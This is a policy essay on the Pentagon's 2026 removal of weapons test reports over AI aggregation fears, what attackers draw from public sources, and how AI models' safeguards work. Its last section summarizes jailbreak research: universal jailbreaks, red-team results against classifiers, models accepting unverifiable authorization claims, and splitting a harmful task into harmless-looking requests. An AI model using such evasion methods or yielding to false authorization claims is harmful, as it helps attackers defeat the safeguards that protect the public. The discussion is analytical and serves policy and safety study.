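The US Defense Department restricted access to its weapons test reports on July 30, 2026, citing AI as the reason, whereas AI hardly figured in Germany's debate. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether weapons work before the military buys them in large numbers, took down the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. It moved them to a secure network that requires a Common Access Card, which the department issues to military personnel and certain other government staff and contractors. Researchers outside those groups can't apply for access, so the reports have been withdrawn from the public rather than gated.

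The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by Babel, a Ukrainian news site. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to turn scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of critical infrastructure and defenses. The reports concern weapons, and the department does not seem to have explained publicly how they would expose infrastructure.

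### What the reports are for

Congress created the testing office in 1983 after soldiers in Vietnam died with malfunctioning rifles and an expensive antiaircraft gun failed its tests. The law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to see whether typical military users can fight with the weapon. A missile launcher that works for the manufacturer's engineers on a clear day may not work for a tired crew in the rain.

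The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons but has no power to stop a purchase, according to a 2025 CNN story carried by KTVZ. The office's influence therefore depends on people reading its findings and acting on them. Congress uses the reports when deciding what to fund, and publishing them lets voters and reporters see what Congress knew at the time.

Some of the office's findings describe the state of a program rather than a way to defeat a weapon. In March 2026, the office said it would not have enough data to judge the Army's first hypersonic missile until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). A member of Congress deciding how many missiles to buy would want to know that, but it would give an enemy little more than a reason to doubt the missile.

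### What the law requires

Two provisions of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces, are relevant to the removal. The first requires the director to send Congress a report by January 31 that summarizes each year's testing. If the report is classified or "controlled unclassified" (not secret, but with limits on who may see it), the director must also send a version that is neither.

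Congress added the words about controlled information in December 2022. The old wording had required only an "unclassified" version, and a controlled report could arguably meet that requirement. Earlier in 2022, the office had moved many performance details out of the public report and into a controlled version for officials and lawmakers, Breaking Defense reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the department would abuse the restriction to hide failures in major weapons programs.

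The second provision requires the department to post on a public website any report it is legally required to send to Congress. Before 2013 it only had to supply such reports on request, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to reports submitted after December 26, 2013, so it covers roughly the second half of the 25 years. The U.S. Code also exempts classified and proprietary information, anything exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and anything else the secretary of defense determines should stay private for national security.

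The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has followed the testing office for years, says the removal appears to violate both provisions and that it is unclear how a wish for better security could override them. The second provision does have an exception for security, though, which POGO does not discuss. But the exception requires a determination by the secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the department does not seem to have announced one.

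The department also has to explain why a report that needed no limits on who could see it now needs a login. It could answer that, because of AI, a report that was safe to publish in 2015 no longer is. The law also doesn't say how long a posted report must stay online, so the legal objection is probably stronger against withholding the next report than against taking down the old ones.

The reference to critical infrastructure suggests another possible basis for withholding the reports, a 2011 law on the department's infrastructure security information. The law lets the department withhold this information, but only after a written finding on the public interest. The department does not appear to have cited the law or published such a finding.

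### The critics and the copies

On August 12, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, asked Hegseth to restore the reports immediately. In their letter, published by Warren's office (2026), they wrote that Congress had always intended the reports to be public and that the removal looked like an attempt to avoid disclosing what people need to know about expensive weapons. They asked, "What analysis drove this decision?" and requested an answer by August 26.

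The department does not appear to have published an answer or reversed the removal by early December. No later audit or law seems to address the removal either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had finished its review of the testing office in June. The House Armed Services Committee had reported its 2027 defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8800* (2026), on June 15.

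The removal was also incomplete. On August 17, 18 days after the links disappeared, POGO found that the annual reports were still on the department's website. POGO republished them, along with the office's lists of the programs it oversees. When Responsible Statecraft asked about the files, a defense official did not deny that they were still available. Removing links mostly hinders people who browse a website and does much less against software that searches for documents, which was the threat the department had described. If officials had been convinced that foreign AI systems would mine the reports, they would presumably have deleted the files first, although carelessness could also explain why they left them up.

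The department had taken the same reports off its website once before, after September 11. They were still offline when the Center for Public Integrity wrote about them at least three years later, so the public's online access over the past 25 years has not been continuous. But while the reports were offline, the department still gave printed copies to anyone who asked, a publisher sold electronic access, and two watchdog groups posted material from the reports. Tom Christie, who ran the testing office from 2001 to 2005, said the thinking behind the removal had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online.

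Another removal failed even though the department had a better reason for it. In 2006 it took down an inspector general's report on serious security flaws in a missile defense network. RAND had wanted to protect information about unrepaired faults of this kind. After the removal, a trade publication posted its own copy of the report, according to Nextgov's *DOD removes missile defense system report from Web site* (2006).

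### The suspicion of other motives

Critics doubt the AI explanation partly because the department had already weakened the office. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut the office's authorized civilian staff from 126 to 30. By GAO's count, the number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 that year, though POGO gives lower figures for both. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. Some of the remaining staff had taken on programs in areas they did not know well.

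Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that the department gutted the office before asking for a $1.5 trillion budget. He pointed to Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system that he expects to do badly in realistic tests. Defense officials put its cost at about $175 billion, while outside estimates range from $1.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion.

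The department had rejected this suspicion in 2025, saying the staff cuts had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and were meant to remove redundant work. Hegseth predicted in his order that they would save more than $300 million a year. Congress was apparently unconvinced, because in the defense authorization act for 2026 it amended the U.S. Code to require the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The department described the removal of the reports as "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security.

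Two other decisions make that description harder to accept. In July 2026, the department told GAO that its entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was controlled information and could not be released. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) quotes a GAO official saying this had never happened in two decades of such reports. The testing office also put its oversight list behind the card login. DOT&E's *Publications* page had earlier linked to a version that the office approved for public release on May 21, ten weeks before it removed the annual reports. A list of program names reveals little about how a weapon might fail, but it shows which programs have lost independent oversight.

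Officials may sincerely fear AI and also welcome less criticism. Their argument could be correct whatever their motives, but those motives affect how far anyone should trust a security judgment that comes without evidence.

### What AI could add to the reports

The argument has some merit. People outside the test range cannot see how a missile performed in a trial the way they can see a power plant from the road. Babel describes the testing office's reports and GAO's yearly assessments as the main open sources on major defense programs. The information in these documents would therefore come closer to meeting RAND's test of uniqueness than most of the maps that agencies withdrew after 2001. Some of the findings would also be useful to an enemy.

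The claim about aggregation is the weak part of the argument. Scattered records are somewhat protected because collecting them is tedious, but the testing office already does the collecting in its annual report. If each report ran to 400 pages, all 25 would come to 10,000 pages, and an analyst who read 200 pages a day would finish in ten working weeks. A foreign intelligence service could easily have done that in 2005. AI makes the reading faster and cheaper, but the labor was never much of an obstacle to the adversaries the department worries about most.

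AI might contribute more by combining the reports with other public material. The department could test its claim by giving two teams the same AI agent and the same access to the public internet, but giving only one team the reports. Experts with security clearances would count the weaknesses each team found that were real, serious, still unrepaired and not stated in any single source. If the team with the reports found 20 and the other found 19, the reports would add very little. If the counts were 20 and 5, there would be a good case for restricting the passages that led to the extra findings. The department could publish the counts without revealing the weaknesses, or show the full results to the armed services committees in private.

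Even a result of 20 to 5 would not justify withdrawing the old reports, because an adversary can keep using existing copies. The old reports also describe many problems the military has since repaired. Suppose each report describes the same number of new flaws and the military repairs a fifth of the remaining ones every year. The newest five reports would describe about two-thirds of the unrepaired flaws, and the oldest ten about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and some flaws last for decades, but any steady rate of repair makes the newest reports the most sensitive.

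The whole series, unlike any single report, might still reveal which problems the military keeps failing to fix. That could interest an enemy, but it would also be among the most useful things for Congress to know before it pays for another version of the same weapon.

### The next report

The case for restriction is stronger for future reports, because nobody outside the government has a copy yet and the weapon flaws they describe are more likely to be current. But Congress and the public also need these reports most, since a warning about a weapon is most useful before the government has bought it.

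The law already lets the director deal with this by writing a restricted version and a public one. Suppose testers find that a new truck breaks down every 200 miles instead of every 1,000, and that a particular kind of radio signal disables its brakes. Congress and the public need the breakdown rate to judge whether the truck is worth buying, and it doesn't show an enemy how to attack the truck. The details of the signal belong in the restricted version because an enemy could use them to disable the brakes. The public version could say that the brakes have a serious fault and whether the manufacturer has fixed it.

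Officials could misuse this arrangement by moving embarrassing results into the restricted version, as Warren feared in 2022. GAO or the armed services committees could compare the two versions each year and object to any omission without a security reason. Deciding which passages to restrict also takes people who understand both the weapon and the threat, and the office now has far fewer of them, so it is more likely to restrict a whole report than to edit one carefully. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for GAO and the Senate, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their informative content. If he is right, the recent ones are less useful to both Congress and an enemy.

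The defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would be public. The next one is due by January 31, 2027. Congress must receive a version that requires no limits on access, so a member could publish the report even if the department keeps its own copy behind the login.

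## What attackers have taken from public sources, and what AI adds

The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to mine its test reports, but it does not seem to have published evidence that anyone had done so. Evidence of what attackers read exists for some attacks and plots, mostly in court records, but people often conclude too much from it.

Withdrawing a public record stops an attack only if the attacker needs that record and can't replace it. If the record is merely convenient, withdrawing it slows him down. For example, a burglar with a town map on his phone may have used it to find the house, but he may not have needed it, because he could have followed the street signs.

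### Plots against the US power grid

In a neo-Nazi plot that US authorities foiled in February 2023, at least one plotter used public maps. Brandon Russell, of Florida, recruited Sarah Beth Clendaniel, who lived near Baltimore, to attack electrical substations in the region. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced to 20 Years*, evidence at Russell's trial showed that he had posted links to open-source infrastructure maps that showed where substations were. Clendaniel picked five substations as targets, and the two planned to cause more than $75 million in damage.

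Russell used the available maps, at least to encourage other people. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement that Clendaniel chose her five targets from those maps. She probably didn't need them, since substations are large outdoor installations and she lived in the area. The maps also contained only information for choosing targets. Russell talked about a "cascading failure", in which one outage sets off others, but there is no mention in the announcement of data on how Baltimore's grid would respond.

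Russell and Clendaniel had described their plans to a confidential informant, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by Law & Crime, so the plot didn't fail for lack of information.

One case can't show what attackers usually do. The broadest count of such cases is *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a study published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. It covers 194 attacks and plots by domestic extremists against US infrastructure and related businesses between 1970 and mid-2025. The researchers recorded details such as the date, place, type of target, method, outcome and the attackers' affiliation and ideology, but not where the attackers got their information. They could probably add this for many of the foiled plots, because they found most of those in indictments, plea agreements and sentencing papers, which sometimes describe what a defendant had read.

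The study still offers some indirect evidence. Environmental and animal-rights extremists carried out or planned 142 of the 194 attacks, mostly against targets connected to a grievance, such as timber company offices, laboratories, car dealerships and a ski resort. An attacker with a grievance against a particular site already knows where it is. These groups typically watched a target secretly before attacking it, so they got their planning information by direct observation, as RAND's researchers would have expected.

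Far-right and anti-government extremists account for the other 52 cases, all but seven of them since 2010. They more often want to disrupt a whole system, especially the power grid, so they would gain more from knowing which sites matter most. Public infrastructure data probably help this group, if they help any domestic attackers. Part of the recent increase may come from better records, since courts and agencies document foiled plots much more fully than they did in the 1970s.

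*Mayhem, Murder, and Misdirection* (Krill and Clifford, 2022) examines 94 people charged in federal court between 2016 and 2022 with planning extremist attacks. Of these, 35 had planned to attack critical infrastructure. The 19 jihadists among them concentrated on commercial and government buildings and the emergency services, which mostly have public addresses. Of the 16 white supremacists, 13 planned to attack the energy sector, and prosecutors charged 11 of those 13 after 2020. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that terrorists choose targets according to their goals, their resources and how well a site is protected, so a plotter with an excellent map may still lack a weapon and accomplices.

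Court records are also biased, because they cover people who were caught. Russell posted his maps for others to see and talked to an informant. A careful attacker who read public records and told nobody would be harder to catch and so less likely to appear in the data. The Berlin arsonists, whose choice of target remains unexplained, may have been this careful.

Investigators could learn more from ordinary cases. The Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical attacks on the US grid in 2022, including vandalism, up 77 percent from 2021. If police recorded in every solved case what the attacker had read and whether he had visited the site, a few years of notes would be better evidence of what attackers take from public sources than the existing studies are.

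### Labeled maps of bases that Iran struck

The Iran war provided many more attacks to examine. Iranian strikes have damaged at least 20 US military sites in seven countries since February 2026. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) looked at what the public could see of four of the largest and most heavily damaged bases. Vandermeersch works for Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources.

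Google Maps had dozens of labels on the bases, for headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points. Users had added reviews and photographs, and the US military had published pictures of its own. At one camp in Kuwait, Iran destroyed several labeled buildings, including one whose reviews showed when it was busiest.

This is one of the few concrete examples of aggregation in the debate. A label shows what a building is for, a photograph shows how it is built, and a review shows when people are inside. Together they provide some of the attack planning information that RAND considered scarce, and nobody had to break in to get it. Soldiers and visitors had posted much of it for each other's convenience, so an audit of official publications would have missed it.

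It is unclear whether Iran used the labels. Experts told Vandermeersch that such information could have helped Iran choose targets but cautioned that Iran had other sources. Finding labels on destroyed buildings proves little by itself. If missiles destroyed ten buildings on a base where 40 of 100 had labels, about four of the ten would have labels even if the labels made no difference. A researcher would also have to count the labeled buildings that survived and the unlabeled ones that were destroyed. Even if eight of the ten had labels, that wouldn't prove Iran used them, because a headquarters is more likely than a storage shed both to have a label and to be targeted.

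Iran also had better sources than a map with user reviews. CNN reported that it used Russian satellite images, and a Saudi analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* attributed the state of the conflict to Russia's capabilities. According to Reuters, US officials believed that someone was using commercially sold location data to target their troops. Although the military had tried to prohibit it, hundreds of service members in the region were still sharing information through fitness apps eight years after such apps first exposed the layout of bases, Task & Purpose reported.

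The strikes were well informed. Analysts found few signs of random impacts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and Iran seemed to have deliberately targeted critical infrastructure and troop accommodation. But because satellites, location data and fitness apps were also available, the labels fail RAND's test of uniqueness for an attacker like Iran. They might matter more to a small militia with a few drones and no help from Russia.

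Restrictions during the war also had a drawback. Many commercial satellite companies limited public access to their sharpest images, but Iran published its own satellite pictures of the damage. Experts told DW, the German broadcaster, that faked satellite images had become far more common during the conflict, partly because AI makes them trivial to produce, and the limits on real images added to the problem because fewer people could check the fakes against them.

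Journalists needed the same material to find out what had happened to the bases. One service member complained to CBS News that the military had not told the American public about major damage. Vandermeersch confirmed that a photograph of a wrecked building showed the camp's gym by matching it with satellite imagery and the label on Google Maps.

### A blur on one map

Companies, as well as governments, can restrict information. In late October 2026, Apple Maps began to blur satellite images of several US military bases and space facilities, as Marsden reported in *Apple Maps starts blurring US military bases* (2026). Google Maps continued to show the same places clearly. Apple has not explained the change, and it isn't known whether the government asked for it.

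The blurring was inconsistent even within Apple's map. At one site it covered the airfield but not the launch pads, and two bomber bases that were initially clear were later blurred. A blur may also draw attention to a site by showing that somebody considers it sensitive.

An attacker who wants a picture of one of these bases can switch to Google in a few seconds, so the measure provides almost no protection. It also does almost no harm, because Apple's customers can switch too. The measure would work only if every company with comparable images, including foreign ones, adopted it.

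A 1997 US law limits the detail of satellite images of Israel that American companies may sell. In 2020 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit from two meters to 0.4 meters, so a patch of ground that had filled one pixel could now fill 25. The department made the change because foreign companies were offering comparable images, in effect applying a test of uniqueness.

### AI in attacks on computer networks

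The best official evidence that attackers benefit from AI concerns computer intrusions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. (A presidential order directs agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") The attackers' AI agents handle several stages of an intrusion, from studying a network to copying data out of it.

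According to the warning, these agents make decisions quickly, modify requests that fail, and use login details as soon as they find them. They also chain together individually minor configuration mistakes until they control the system. Combining small weaknesses in this way is a form of aggregation, and AI clearly makes it faster in this case.

But the agents find most of these mistakes by probing live systems, which immediately show whether a guess is right. Nobody can test ideas on a dam or a substation thousands of times a minute from another country. An agent that reads public documents about a physical site gets no such feedback, so it may combine them into a convincing but wrong account.

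Public records played at least a small part in the intrusions. The FBI lists public logs of website security certificates among the data the attackers collected. These logs let website owners and browser makers catch forged certificates, and closing them would make forgery easier. The FBI did not suggest closing them. It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet, repairing the faults that lead to critical systems, and setting up networks to cut off stolen login details automatically.

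The warning also includes no measure of how much AI added. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools but gave no number.

The main risk these campaigns pose to infrastructure records is probably the theft of gated files. Utilities, consultants and agencies keep such files on their computers, and criminals had already stolen some from an engineering firm in 2022, without any known help from AI agents. If AI doubled the risk for each of the 1,000 organizations in the earlier example of gated grid data, the chance of at least one theft in a year would rise from 63 to 86 percent. An agency that moves a record from its website to a login system because of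 AI should therefore assess how well that system would withstand an AI-enabled intrusion.

AI can also extract information that nobody has written down. Before and during the Iran war, a Chinese company reportedly published satellite images of US military sites in which an AI tool had found and tagged the forces. This work used to require a national intelligence agency. Removing documents from a website doesn't prevent it, because the tool analyzes images.

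### Matching people and matching sites

Re-identification, which means working out whom an anonymous record describes, is the easiest example of aggregation to understand. Suppose a town has 8,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so roughly 87 percent of the residents have a combination that nobody else in town shares. If a hospital removed the names from its records but kept birth dates and sexes, anyone with a second list that gave names, birth dates and sexes could combine the two to link most patients to their illnesses, which would be impossible with either list alone.

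That method needs two lists with the same columns. An AI agent can attempt the same kind of matching with ordinary prose, for example by noticing that two anonymous accounts mention the same job, town and unusual hobby. It can also read far more accounts than a person would have patience for.

The danger only partly applies to infrastructure. Re-identification works because a person's name is already on some list, and the searcher only has to match it. Records about a power plant usually include the plant's name or address, so people could always match them fairly easily. An attacker who has collected them all may still lack a fact about the inside of the plant, and matching the records won't reveal that fact if none of them contains it.

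An AI agent could sometimes infer a detail that public documents don't state. For example, a planning application might give the size of a room, and a supplier's brochure might list the only machine that fits. An engineer could make the same inference, though perhaps not for every plant in the country in one afternoon. Anyone considering removing records on these grounds would first need to know how often such inferences succeed and how often they produce a confident mistake, and success at matching people doesn't establish either rate.

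### How to measure uplift

Biologists have tested a similar question: whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

A study of attack planning should copy two features of this design. The study randomly assigned access to the AI, so the groups should have differed in little else. The novices also had to do the work, which is harder than answering questions about it. A model may answer exam questions very well and still not help a beginner carry out the task.

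The result offers only limited reassurance. The models dated from mid-2025 and are several generations old. The trial was also small enough to miss a real effect. If 20 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect a rise to 40 percent about three times in four, but a rise to 30 percent less than one time in three. A result in biology is also weak evidence about infrastructure, because laboratory work demands manual skill, while AI agents are best at finding and combining documents. AI could well help more with planning an attack than with laboratory work.

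The Pentagon cited no comparable trial of attack planning in its public explanation. If a government or an AI company has privately run such a trial, it could publish the aggregate results without revealing anything about a real site.

Researchers could avoid real sites by inventing a utility, as engineers have invented whole power grids, and writing several thousand fictional public records about it. Participants would try to work out certain facts about the utility from the records, half with an AI agent and half with an ordinary search engine. Within each half, some would get all the records and others would get a set from which officials had removed whatever they considered sensitive.

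Suppose that with all the records available, 20 percent of people using the search engine succeed and 50 percent of those using the agent do, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If removing the sensitive records cuts the agent users' success to 12 percent, the officials have found the right records to restrict. If it cuts their success only to 48 percent, the agent has found the same facts elsewhere, and the officials have taken records away from the public with almost no security benefit. Researchers could not distinguish these outcomes by testing only the AI or only the records.

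People who invent records for a trial would probably not think of sources like the diving magazine and television episode in which RAND's researchers found some of the most revealing details about an oil platform. The trial would then make withdrawing information look more effective than it is. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking people who had not seen the list of sensitive facts to write some of the records.

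### The mosaic argument in law

Without such measurements, US agencies have relied on the mosaic argument in court to defend refusing requests for information. The government used the argument often in the Reagan years, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. The argument then attracted little notice until after September 11, when agencies began to assert it more aggressively, according to the Yale Law Journal's page on the legal scholar David E. Pozen.

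Pozen's 2005 article, the first to examine the mosaic theory in detail, argued that the theory is inherently and especially prone to abuse. An agency can show a judge a record it withholds because of its contents, but under the mosaic theory the danger comes from combining the record with other pieces of information. The agency may not name those pieces, and it can only guess what an adversary already knows. The theory also fits a record better the more innocent the record looks.

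Charles Davis, who has studied government secrecy for two decades, published an article on the theory in 2011. He later told Defense Media Network he was disturbed that a range of agencies were increasingly using the theory to refuse requests. He thought it was so ambiguous that the government could use it to justify withholding whatever it deemed dangerous.

AI gives the agencies a better argument than they had in 2005. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), makes it in her graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*. Congress designed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for paper, but agencies now release whole databases. They also can't ask requesters why they want a record, a rule lawyers call the "blind requester" principle. Simmons says sophisticated actors are using large requests and strategic lawsuits to reconstruct databases that the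 government considers sensitive for law enforcement. In *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Seldon says only that people could do this.

Simmons writes about law enforcement data, so her argument is closer to the hospital example than to a power plant. A large release about individual cases contains many fields that someone could match with other releases, while infrastructure records carry less of that risk. A newspaper or university may also rebuild an immigration database to check on ICE, and an ICE official has some reason to see such a project as a threat. But a hostile intelligence service could send the same records request, and the law gives the agency no way to tell the requesters apart.

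Her proposals are more moderate than withdrawal. She wants agencies to consider combinations of information, apply the government's existing data protection methods, and use AI to check for risks before releasing anything. The last idea could make the mosaic argument testable, like the two-team trial suggested for the Pentagon's reports. If an AI agent found nothing more with a record than without it, the agency could no longer use the mosaic argument to withhold that record. If the agent did find more, the result would itself need protection, as FERC's study of the grid did.

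AI could also help people who request records. In *FOIA's Future*, Baron and Wilczek (2026) speculate about how AI agents might transform records requests over the coming decades. Agencies have backlogs, too few staff and a growing volume of electronic files, and a person who doesn't know what a file is called may never find it. An agent that could locate the right inspection report for a resident would make FOIA work far better, but it would also make scattered records easier to combine. Congress can't get that benefit without some of that risk unless it requires people to explain why they want records, which would turn FOIA into a form of gating.

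An agency may make a mosaic argument, which holds that a record is dangerous when combined with other information. It should at least have to describe that other information to a judge in private, show that the record isn't available elsewhere, and explain what an adversary could do with the combination. RAND's audit doesn't help with the third requirement because it excluded combinations. The first two are factual questions, and an agency that can't answer them probably hasn't looked into them.

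### What better search does to a withdrawal

A simple calculation shows why AI makes withdrawing some information less effective and strengthens the case for withdrawing other information. Suppose a plan depends on a common fact, such as a facility's location, that appears in four public sources, any one of which is enough. Assume that a person searching by hand has a 50% chance of finding each source, that an AI agent has a 90% chance, and that each source is found independently of the others.

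Suppose the plan also depends on a rare item that only one source contains, such as an unrepaired fault. The table gives the chance that the searcher finds what the plan requires.

| What is public | Search by hand (50% per source) | Search by agent (90% per source) |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact only, all four sources | 94% | 99.99% |
| Common fact only, one source withdrawn | 88% | 99.9% |
| Common fact and rare item, everything public | 47% | 90% |
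| Common fact and rare item, one source of the common fact withdrawn | 44% | 90% |
| Common fact and rare item, rare item withdrawn | 0% | 0% |

Withdrawing one source of the common fact lowers the chance of finding it by about six percentage points for someone searching by hand, but by less than a tenth of a point for the AI agent. A government that removes one of several maps because of AI therefore barely hinders attackers who use AI, while making the information harder to find for residents who search by hand.

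Removing the rare item, by contrast, takes 47 points from the hand searcher and 90 from the agent. Before AI, poor indexing gave a document some protection because people often failed to find it. An agent removes most of that protection, so an item that was reasonably safe in an obscure file may now need to be restricted.

The zeros in the last row are too low for any information that has already been public. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a copy survives or that the missing item can be inferred from other records, and that the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time when either is true. Its overall chance of success after the withdrawal is then about 18 percent. That is still far below 90 percent, but it would rise with each improvement in AI's ability to infer missing facts.

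The assumption that the four maps are independent also matters. If they all copy their data from one federal database, a searcher who finds any of them gets the same information, mistakes included, and closing the database would eventually make all four out of date. Outdated data is hardly a problem for a searcher looking for a fixed structure such as a dam, but for a list of current faults, withdrawing the original source would hinder the searcher much more than the table suggests.

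The mosaic argument is strongest for a plan that requires many rare items. If a plan needs ten, each in a different source, a person searching by hand has about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding them all, while the agent has a 35 percent chance. The agent is about 350 times as likely to find all ten, even though it is hardly better than a person at finding a common fact. An official who reviewed the ten records separately might see nothing wrong with any of them.

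Such a plan is also the easiest to block, because it fails if any one of the ten items is missing and the attacker can't do without it. The officials can restrict only the item that residents, researchers and reporters would miss least. If they worry that a copy has survived, they can restrict a second one. If each item has an independent 20 percent chance of a surviving copy, the chance that copies of both have survived is 4 percent, and the other eight items can stay public.

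## Safeguards in AI models compared with restrictions on information

An agency can restrict only the records it controls, but an AI developer can stop its model from using any record it can read to help plan attacks. This includes private maps, foreign websites and surviving copies of files that a government has withdrawn. The safeguard does not stop people from using those records without the model.

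The main difficulty with safeguards in AI models is identifying which users to stop, because attackers and legitimate users can type the same request. For example, someone might ask an AI agent to collect the public records on every water plant in a state and rank the plants by how many people a failure would affect. An emergency planner might use the list to decide where to store generators, a reporter might compare it with the state's repair budget, and an attacker might use it to choose a target.

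People ask single questions about infrastructure for ordinary reasons. Students ask how a water plant works, and home buyers ask what lies upstream. Any harm comes from combining the answers and from the user's purpose. A model often receives only some of the questions, and it has to rely on what the user says about their purpose.

### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using the company's Claude models to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, including electricity, water and transport systems. It also forbids interfering with military bases.

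These rules depend on the purpose of a request, so they prohibit the attacker's list of water plants but allow the planner's and the reporter's. The policy also restricts compiling personal data from several sources into profiles of individuals, but it has no equivalent clause about infrastructure records. A ban on compiling those records would also block a lot of legitimate work.

If Anthropic suspects that a customer has violated its policy, it can warn the customer, slow down or limit the account, or close it. It can also agree on different terms with some government customers. The policy gives the company grounds to act, but it doesn't stop people who lie about their purpose unless the company notices the misuse.

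### Trained refusals

Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. People rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give answers more like the ones those raters prefer. A model trained this way might respond to a request for the ranked list by complying, refusing, or asking what the list is for. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models.

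Asking users about their purpose works on people who disclose their plans, as the plotters against Baltimore's substations did to an informant, but it does little against a careful liar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers, but anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more safeguards.

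Anthropic tested how the model handled clearly harmful and clearly benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its additional safeguards switched off.

| | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Benign requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. With claude.ai's system prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. Anthropic graded strictly, so some answers that discouraged the harm still failed because they included too much detail. The results are averages over many subjects, and they provide little evidence about the list of water plants, which is neither clearly harmful nor clearly benign.

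People also try to defeat refusals. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers train models against known attacks, and attackers keep finding new ones.

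### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Someone who gets the main model to answer a request it would normally refuse still has to get the answer past the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little computation monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. This classifier uses more computation but is more accurate, and it judges each answer together with the question. The system flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to extract answers to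 eight weapons questions, and none found a method that got answers to all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

In February 2026, however, a month after the paper came out, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Defenses have still improved a great deal. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the institute could bypass every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Protection varies substantially among developers and kinds of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security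 Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Fable 5.1's classifiers did well in outside tests of computer security. An automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested the model for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

None of these results concerns public records about physical sites. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules about weapons. Experts can describe a dangerous recipe fairly precisely, and few people have an innocent need for one. It is much harder to write a rule that blocks an attacker's request for a list of water treatment plants but allows a planner's.

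For computer security, Anthropic blocks work that helps attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in a program's source code, which the program's owner is likely to have, but not in the compiled version, which outsiders can often get. Under a similar rule for infrastructure, a model might help people who upload a utility's own drawings and refuse those who assemble public records about the utility. But this could also block reporters and residents, who are outsiders too, and a stolen drawing looks the same as one uploaded by its owner.

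This problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose a million people a day ask an AI model about infrastructure, and ten of them are planning attacks. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would block about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker caught. With a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent, it would block about 500, or 56 for each attacker caught. Cunningham and colleagues reached 0.05 percent on traffic that mostly had nothing to do with weapons. A classifier for infrastructure would probably make more mistakes, because it would have to distinguish attackers from innocent people who ask nearly the same questions.

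A person can also split a task into requests that each look harmless, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time may miss the connection.

### Filtering the training data

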